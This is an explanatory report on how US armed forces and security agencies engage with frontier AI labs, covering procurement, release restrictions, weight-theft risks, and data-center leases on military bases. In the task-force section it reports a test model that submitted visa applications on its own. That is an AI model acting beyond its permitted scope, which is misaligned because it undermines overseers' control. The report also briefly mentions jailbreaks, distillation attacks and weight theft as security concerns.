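# Military involvement in civilian AI development and the national security case for controlling frontier AI

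## What counts as military involvement in civilian AI?

Military involvement in civilian AI means the part that armed forces and security agencies play in the work of private AI companies. An army may lease land to such a company, guard its buildings, hire its staff or buy its software. A government may go further and decide what the company can release, or take the company over. The Washington research institute CSIS noted in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that the US Department of Defense played a major role in developing the internet, microprocessors and space exploration, whereas commercial incentives have mostly shaped advanced AI. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, so armed forces that want the technology have to get it from companies that also sell to banks, hospitals and the general public.

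### What a frontier lab does and what it owns

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their researchers design a model and train it, a process in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. Staff then refine and test the model, and the company sells access to it over the internet while training the next one. California wrote a version of this definition into law in SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law applies to "frontier developers", entities that trained, or began to train, a model requiring very large amounts of computation. It does not cover a firm that only builds an app on another company's model. The law has a separate category for large developers, and legislators raised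 its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A lab has three assets worth stealing or attacking, and they need different kinds of protection.

The first is its people. Researchers know which methods worked and which failed, and they can take that knowledge to a competitor or a foreign government.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor, but a thief who copies them can easily run the model. The study also found that their size helps the defender. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard.

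The third asset is compute, which means the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. Theft matters less here, although smugglers do move individual chips. The larger danger is that an attacker destroys the equipment or cuts off its power and cooling.

Models are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Many technologies are dual-use in the loose sense that a factory could switch from trucks to tanks, but a frontier model does both jobs with the same weights. CSIS reported that Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected companies to find and repair flaws in important software. The Cairo Review article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cited reports that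 a US intelligence agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese networks.

### Offices, training centers and cloud data centers

"An AI site" can mean at least three things, and a proposal to protect one of them may make little sense for another.

An office is where staff work, keep their laptops and talk to each other. The model weights are normally stored elsewhere, and staff access them over a network. The threats are the same ones any company with valuable secrets faces: a recruited insider, a stolen password or an intruder.

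A training data center is an industrial plant. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will draw about as much electricity as the city of Seattle, cover 875 acres, cost $32 billion, and hold more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. A few thousand people from several organizations are working on its construction, and vetting them all is difficult. Its location can't be kept secret because the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. A training site can be built almost anywhere with enough power, because it doesn't have to respond quickly to users. It also concentrates a lot of value in one place, which is why Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), treated the location of training sites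 as a strategic question.

A cloud data center serves many customers at once. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Middle Eastern facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the strikes caused outages at banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region. The US military is also an AWS customer, and ran Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. An Iranian news agency cited the military connection as the reason for striking the Bahrain site. Whether the strikes affected any military computing is unknown. Either way, a soldier guarding such a building would be protecting a bank's payment system as well as the military's software. Customers can be even more mixed in colocation, where several companies lease racks in the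 same building. Lawfare has warned that American and Chinese firms sometimes share a building this way.

Analysts disagree about how close a cloud data center must be to its users. Brookings argued that inference, the computing that answers users' queries, benefits from being nearby because delays matter. Epoch AI calculated that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Epoch's arithmetic is persuasive for chatbots, though not for self-driving cars and games, and it weakens the commercial argument for placing data centers in exposed countries.

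The company that owns a data center may not be the one using its chips, and outsiders often do not know who is. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, one of the largest sites in the United States, as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### Six forms of involvement

A government can provide land, protect sites, exchange personnel, buy services, direct development or release, or own the developer, listed here from least to most state control.

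Leasing out land is the form of involvement that gives the military the least say. In March 2026 the US Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The Army would use enhanced-use leases, which are long leases of underused military land to private developers in return for rent or services. The companies would pay for, build and run the data centers. Neither lease was final at that point. By late November the Army was looking for developers at nine bases (Wilkins, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, 2026).

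Owners usually protect their own data centers. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* lists the usual measures, including fences, cameras, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, none of which stops a drone. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon asked the governments of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to strengthen the defenses of its sites, the news site Statement reported in *Middle East*, but such a request is far short of stationing troops there.

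People also move between the military and AI companies. Dan Driscoll, who promoted the base leases in March as secretary of the Army, joined OpenAI in November for a national security role (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). This was a private hire and gave the government no formal power over OpenAI. In the other direction, the Army Reserve has a unit for technology executives, Detachment 201. Such moves rank above guarding a fence as military involvement because these people can influence decisions inside the company or the military.

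Buying services is the most common form of military involvement. On August 31, 2026, officials announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's internal portal for AI tools (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The news outlet The Intercept went to court for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship as intimate. A supplier that refuses the military's conditions can lose its business. After Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude, officials prepared to move all classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

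Direction begins when officials decide what a company may build or release. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or details, and that Anthropic said the problem was limited. It remained unclear which agency, if any, had the authority to decide.

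The last form is government ownership, but the US government owns no part of any frontier lab. The closest case is the Trump administration's stake in Intel, which makes chips, not frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in the labs themselves. Nationalization is the transfer of a company, or of control over it, from private owners to the state. Some writers use "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in government control over companies that stay privately owned.

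This order ranks involvement by control over the models, which does not depend on how many soldiers are present. Soldiers can surround a data center without controlling what its tenant trains, and a civilian official can delay a release with a phone call. The middle of the order is debatable. The Cairo Review sketches a different sequence for the United States, in which the government first gains visibility into the labs, then requires permission for some training and deployment, and only after that becomes deeply entangled with them through classified work and defense procurement. This sequence places heavy procurement above control of release. The two orderings refer to different kinds of purchase. A subscription that the military could cancel next month gives it little influence over a lab with millions of other customers. A lab that depends on defense contracts for its revenue, or on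 officials for its chips and power, is much less able to refuse government requests.

### The American institutions

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. It buys AI services, and its Army, Navy and Air Force control the land that developers want.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is also part of the Pentagon. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own networks, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, has long worked closely with the NSA under a shared commander.

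The Commerce Department is a civilian body that administers export controls on advanced chips and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed.

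An executive order of June 2, 2026 brought the NSA into this work. The agency runs classified tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defense, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model before release. The order rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. This testing doesn't fit any of the six forms exactly. It gives officials knowledge of a model but no veto over it, though the Fable 5 restriction suggests how such knowledge might lead to a veto.

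The National Guard, a reserve force of some 430,000 people, comes up whenever someone proposes to put troops at a data center. Each state's governor commands its Guard by default, according to the Rapid City Post's *Governors split over mobilizing National Guard as Trump seeks more troops*. The president can take command under Title 10 of the US Code, which Voronoi notes does not require the governor's consent.

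### Three separate claims

People arguing about the military and AI often conflate three claims: that AI matters to national security, that the military should be present at AI sites, and that the state should control AI development. Getting from one claim to the next requires a further premise, and the disagreement is usually about that premise.

The importance of AI justifies deploying soldiers only if they would stop the threats that matter. They would help against drones and missiles, since no company runs its own air defense. The case is much weaker for theft of model weights, because a thief is likely to come through the network or through tampered equipment. IAPS takes the danger from China and Russia very seriously, and its main recommendations are a security standard for AI data centers, research funding, shared reports of break-ins, and a shift away from Chinese components. A government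 could carry out all of these without posting any guards. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not as a private business decision. A reader could fully accept that argument and still leave every choice about training and release to the companies.

The military can be present at an AI site without controlling it. At Fort Bliss, the Army would own the land, but Carlyle would operate the data center. The government could also control AI without involving the military, for example if Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license models.

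The Cairo Review offers the best argument for a direct link between the first claim and the third. It contends that when a lab announces that a model is too dangerous for general release, the lab has already conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. The lab has conceded that premise, but the case for state control also depends on officials making the release decision better, or more legitimately, than the company would. Private companies can withhold dangerous products themselves, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos.

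The national security argument is often used for purposes other than military control of AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that when plaintiffs sued over private data centers in Mississippi, alleging that they were operating illegally and polluting the surrounding area, the Justice Department responded that national security required the facilities. The department used the argument to defend a private operator against its neighbors, without involving troops or transferring control of the facilities.

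Claims that are logically separate can still increase political support for each other. The Cairo Review predicts that if frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. This is plausible, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is consistent with it. But it only predicts how officials will behave once they depend on a supplier, and someone who accepts it could equally conclude that the military should avoid becoming so dependent.

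## Why do governments treat frontier AI labs as security assets?

Officials give several reasons for treating AI labs as security assets, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Two reasons are the models' capabilities in hacking and biology. Another is that the US military now relies on commercial models. Officials also fear that China will overtake American labs or steal from them.

### Hacking

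An intruder who finds a flaw in software can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release for general sale, and restricted it to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing.

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Better discovery helps whoever looks first, which can be the defender. Since a defender who already knows about a flaw mainly needs a patch, better exploitation mostly helps attackers, including a government's own hackers.

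Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* describes a period when only some US agencies had Mythos and the White House was still negotiating with Anthropic. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had access, but CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American infrastructure against hackers, did not. Axios did not report what the NSA did with the model. The Cairo Review cited reports of an intelligence agency using it to look for flaws in Chinese networks, which suggest that at least some of the government's use was offensive.

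### Biological and chemical weapons

Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and the fear is that a model could supply it to a novice. Knowledge tests support this fear more strongly than laboratory tests do. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about practical problems in virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices, help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

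The two results are compatible, because a correct written answer doesn't give anyone manual skill or practice with cell cultures. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, as having reached its risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. Neither study tested chemical weapons. The case for state involvement is therefore less well supported here than for hacking, and it depends more on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

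### The military's dependence on commercial models

Early in Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI, on models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and other military bodies had built. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. These figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The 1.7 million includes everyone who has ever tried the portal, so the half million is a better measure of reliance.

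Even that number overstates how much the armed forces need AI to fight. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil largely for office work, and losing it for a week would mostly delay paperwork. Dependence is more serious on classified networks, where staff plan operations and analyze intelligence. Mazol announced that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to the most restricted programs. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first lab to supply models for classified work, OpenAI followed, and Google signed its own deal.

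Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was building infrastructure to let operators switch between models from any vendor, even a Chinese one. This protects the command if one company refuses its terms. It would help much less if every leading American lab refused the same terms, because the command would then have to settle for a weaker model.

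The Pentagon also needs computing capacity to run the models. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that neither the department nor industry had the capacity they would need. A military that rents computing competes for it with other customers, which gives officials a reason to care about data centers as well as models.

### China and the theft of models

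American officials expect the country with the best AI to gain a military and economic advantage. If they are right, a lab's lead over its Chinese rivals is a national asset, whatever the lab does with it. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind the strongest American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That finding is based on people's votes between rival chatbots' answers, so it is little guide to the gap in hacking or weapons design.

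A rival could close the gap faster by stealing a lab's model weights than by doing its own research. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a lab's weights. They judged that labs could not yet protect their weights against the most capable states, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. This is a strong reason for government involvement, because no company has an intelligence service to warn it about foreign spies.

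Thieves also target secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model large numbers of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has long lobbied for restrictions on Chinese AI, so it had an interest in publishing this. If the numbers are right, though, physical security would not have prevented the copying, and Anthropic would have needed to detect the accounts.

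### What the official texts order

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, presents AI as a race that the United States must win and recommends measures for most of the reasons above. Officials would test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. Defense and intelligence agencies would work with AI developers to protect the developers' inventions from hackers and insiders. The Pentagon would seek agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it priority access to computing in a national emergency. The plan also opens its first chapter with a call to remove regulation, and it recommends steering federal AI money away from states whose AI laws it considers burdensome. Each recommendation needed an agency, or sometimes Congress, to carry it out.

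Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 ordered the Pentagon to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. It also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" by the military, a condition at the center of the later dispute with Anthropic. In the strategy, Hegseth claims that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned systems, which may not reliably do what their users intend. That claim is plausible for a tool that drafts supply requests but much harder to defend for one that selects targets, and the strategy covers both.

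On June 5, 2026, three days after his executive order on voluntary testing, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security, the attorney general and the heads of the CIA and FBI, among others. Its main orders correspond closely to the reasons above:

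- **Dependence:** Agencies must quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors and build high-security computing facilities to run future ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). They must also recruit a reserve of outside experts.
- **Theft:** Agencies must help guard frontier models and the data centers that run them against foreign adversaries, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports. The protection extends to distillation by Chinese companies.
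- **Control by suppliers:** A vendor may not disable a system that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, a provision that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) points out to government contractors.

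The last of these, canceling contracts over a company's general conduct, goes furthest because it could penalize a lab for a public position unrelated to how well its product works. A buyer can more reasonably insist that a supplier not switch off a weapon system during a battle.

NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, which had already told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI developers from foreign spies. The view of labs as security assets therefore predates the Trump administration. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the new memorandum reversed the earlier priorities by putting speed ahead of governance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, accusing the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional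 rights and privacy law. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an order he signed days earlier telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor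 David Sacks advise from outside government.

Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is a strong sign that the administration sees AI as a security matter. But the group's other members include officials responsible for competition, federal staffing and finance, and its charter tells it to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation". Trump said the group's purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

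The task force took its first "action" before it had formally met. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Michael is to build a system for labs to report break-ins, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and similar problems to the government (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

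The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. By then it must work out how the government should handle AI. Its members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). They discussed no new laws or rules.

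The most concrete output so far came on December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they had signed with Trump in September. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Missing a deadline breaks no law, but a company that wants defense contracts has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the task force.

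### Who declares the threat, and to whom?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitization. It begins when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside ordinary politics seem justified. It succeeds if the relevant audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts this claim and tolerates the breaking of normal rules. The theory does not cover whether the threat is real. A government can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, and it can also deal with a serious danger through ordinary laws and budgets.

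The theory provides a test for AI: who declares the threat, who has to accept it, and what exceptional measures follow?

The national security case comes mainly from senior officials and the labs. Clayton has called superintelligence a national security issue and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He was describing a loss of leadership, which is not obviously a threat to survival unless one also argues that a rival with better AI could defeat or dominate the United States.

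People who make the national security argument choose their audience according to what they want. The Justice Department made the argument to a court when it defended data centers in Mississippi. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned Congress that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House passed the moratorium that May, but it never became law.

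Few of the measures so far are exceptional. Buying software quickly and paying for secure data centers are ordinary procurement, and a voluntary accord does not require an emergency. The temporary restriction on Fable 5 comes much closer to being exceptional, because officials limited the sale of a commercial product on unclear authority. The rule in NSPM-11 about a company's "pattern of conduct" could become exceptional, depending on how agencies apply it. By this test, the securitization of AI in the United States is partial, because officials constantly use the language of security but have mostly acted through ordinary contracts and voluntary agreements.

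### Security as an argument against regulation

The labs adopted the language of security early. In its March 2025 submission to the White House for the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI also argued that American developers would lose the race if they could not train on copyrighted material as freely as Chinese developers.

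Anthropic also cited competition with China to argue for a larger government role. It asked for tighter export controls on chips, government testing of models for security risks, and classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies. Its proposals were partly self-interested, since export controls would also weaken its Chinese competitors.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that companies and politicians use the AI race to defeat regulation. He calls the underlying belief, that a country must give up safety oversight to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice". He then asks whether the sacrifice would make a country safer, leaving aside whether there is a race. It could do so only if a lead gained through deregulation lasted, if regulation slowed innovation, and if racing without safeguards improved security. Abiri rejects all three premises. He concludes that if every country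 deregulates for fear of the others, all of them become more vulnerable, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

His strongest argument is about the length of the lead, since Chinese developers do catch up within months. Still, even a few months can be valuable. If a lab's model can break into software that rivals' models cannot yet attack, defenders can use that time to fix the software, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to selected organizations first. But the head start helps defenders only if the lab holds the model back from everyone else, so it supports controlling releases more than removing oversight.

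Abiri is less convincing on innovation. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, such as pollution standards, which he notes did not destroy the car industry. But carmakers plan new models years ahead, while a frontier lab may replace its best model within months, so the lab would lose far more of its lead during a six-month review. He also writes that deregulation will put "bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands", which goes well beyond what the trial by Hong and colleagues found for mid-2025 models.

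The usual reply to this kind of criticism is that the capabilities are real, regardless of who profits from saying so. Events since Abiri wrote have strengthened this reply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA's warning supports the reply because the agency doesn't sell models and employs many of the people best qualified to judge a threat to encryption.

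This reply answers the suspicion that labs invented the danger to win favors, but it does not justify deregulation. A real danger is at least as good a reason for oversight as for speed. Members of Congress have reached that conclusion in three recent bills, which would all let the government block dangerous models.

Abiri's account of who benefits also fits 2025 better than late 2026. In 2025, labs cited the race with China when they asked officials for fewer rules. In September 2026, the heads of three of those labs backed a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly. Riley recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Clayton, the intelligence chief, rejected it in an interview about AI and national security, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a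 good strategy."

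## Why are private AI data centers being built on military bases?

Companies that build data centers need large sites with plenty of power, and the US military owns land that it isn't using. Under an enhanced-use lease, a company gets a site and the military gets rent, backup electricity or a share of the computing. Officials defend these leases on national security grounds, although the data centers may be used for little or no military work.

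### How an enhanced-use lease works

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code allows these projects by letting the armed services lease out "non-excess" property, meaning land they want to keep but don't need at the moment. A service first decides which land to offer. The Air Force picked its first five bases by looking at the market, existing infrastructure and strategic importance, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

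The service then publishes a solicitation, or public invitation to bid. One, the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), covered land at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships reported that bidders had to submit a security plan. They also had to plan for at least 100 megawatts of "behind-the-meter" generation, which supplies a site directly instead of through the public grid.

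After comparing bids, the Army conditionally selects a company and negotiates with it exclusively. The Army Corps of Engineers handles these talks and the environmental review. The talks are limited because the Army told bidders in advance that the substantive lease terms were fixed, although it kept the right to discuss the rent further.

The rent must be at least the fair market value of the lease, which the U.S. Army determines through its own appraisal. The company can pay in cash, in kind or both. In its guidance to investors, the Army says payment in kind may be worth more than cash if it provides something the Army would otherwise have to buy. In the Army's hypothetical example, a battery maker pays for land at a Kentucky depot by having a construction firm modernize the depot's rail facilities. A data center company could pay in backup power or computing capacity.

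The company, not the Army, owns the building. The Army's January 2026 terms set a 50-year lease, after which the company must restore the land to its earlier condition. They also required each project to be viable without any money or commitment from the Army.

This arrangement does not require the data center to serve the military. The U.S. Air Force says its sites will "primarily support commercial use", and it neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own. An Air Force unit that wanted to use one would have to sign a separate agreement. In its January solicitation, the Army said its objective was to maximize "the financial return" from the land. When it announced its chosen developers two months later, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the data centers "a critical resource". Both may be true, but the Army gets computing from a lease only if it negotiates for it.

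### From the 2025 order to nine bases

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It directed the military to "identify suitable sites on military installations" and lease them to private developers, as *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* (In These Times) recounts. The Air Force invited bids that October, and the Army followed within months.

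| Invitation to bid | Sites | Purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Robins (Georgia) | Data centers | Proposals |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Dugway | Data centers | Developers conditionally selected for Fort Bliss and Dugway |
| Army, June 2026 | Seven installations | Power plants | Proposals |
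| Army, November 2026 | Nine installations | Power plants, preferably with data centers | Bids due January 18, 2027 |

The Air Force later widened its search to three bases in Alaska, according to 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), an article that draws on Financial Times reporting.

The Army's November round covers Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Sierra Army Depot in California. Leases will last 25 years, half as long as those offered in January, with a possible extension. The Army will consider a power plant on its own but will reject any data center that doesn't come with one. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) lists the technologies the Army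 will accept, including gas turbines, fuel cells, advanced nuclear reactors, and solar panels paired with a source that can run on demand.

Power plants would help most US bases meet new Pentagon rules, which require them to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). A plant built only for emergencies would earn nothing most of the time. A data center gives a private company a reason to pay for the plant because it buys electricity around the clock. The June invitation was for power plants alone (Jamison, 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). The Army requires a plant to restore power to the base within an hour of a grid failure and sustain it for at least 14 days, so the base would need another arrangement for the remaining ten or eleven weeks.

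In the November round, the Army also moved closer to asking for data centers it could use itself. Its first choice is hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the government's construction standard for handling top-secret intelligence, and its second is large commercial AI data centers.

The Army and Air Force have offered land for data centers at 19 installations but have chosen developers for only two, Fort Bliss and Dugway. The Army offered land at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg in both January and November, so it probably found no acceptable bidder the first time.

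Even the two leading projects may not have signed leases. In These Times reports that the Army has leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle. But the Army's March announcement described only a conditional selection, and officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) in April that they had no definitive agreement. In late November, J News Network still described the selection of both companies as conditional. Carlyle appears to have exclusive rights to negotiate for the land, but the lease is unconfirmed.

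### Fort Bliss and El Paso

Fort Bliss is a huge base beside El Paso, a desert city in western Texas. Carlyle's site is on the city's far east side, near homes and an immigrant detention facility. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, told reporters the target was about 100 megawatts of computing by late 2027 and a total demand of 3 gigawatts by 2029. El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity. Its customers' demand reached a record of just over 2.3 gigawatts in 2023.

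The published costs don't match a project of that size. 李 puts the investment at about $2 billion for each of the Army's two projects. Meta is spending $10 billion on a 1-gigawatt data center in El Paso, and at the same rate the 3-gigawatt Fort Bliss complex would cost around $30 billion. Companies count costs differently, and some leave out the chips, but $2 billion could hardly cover more than an early phase. The first 100 megawatts are therefore much more likely to be built than the full complex.

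Nobody has settled where the electricity will come from. In March the property news site Bisnow reported in *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* that the complex would generate its own power. A month later Army officials were still deciding whether El Paso Electric or an independent company would build the plant. They said the most likely source was natural gas turbines, which would emit large amounts of carbon dioxide as well as harmful particles.

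Water is also scarce. The Army rated El Paso's water risk "extremely high" in its own solicitation. Most of the base's water comes from its wells, and a data center using them would draw on the Hueco Bolson aquifer, the city's main source. Fitzgerald promised that the facility would be "water neutral", meaning it would replace as much water as it consumed. The Army had not explained how, and El Paso Water, the city's utility, had no details. In its November solicitation, the Army asked bidders at the nine other bases to avoid aquifers, a sensible condition that Fort Bliss may not meet.

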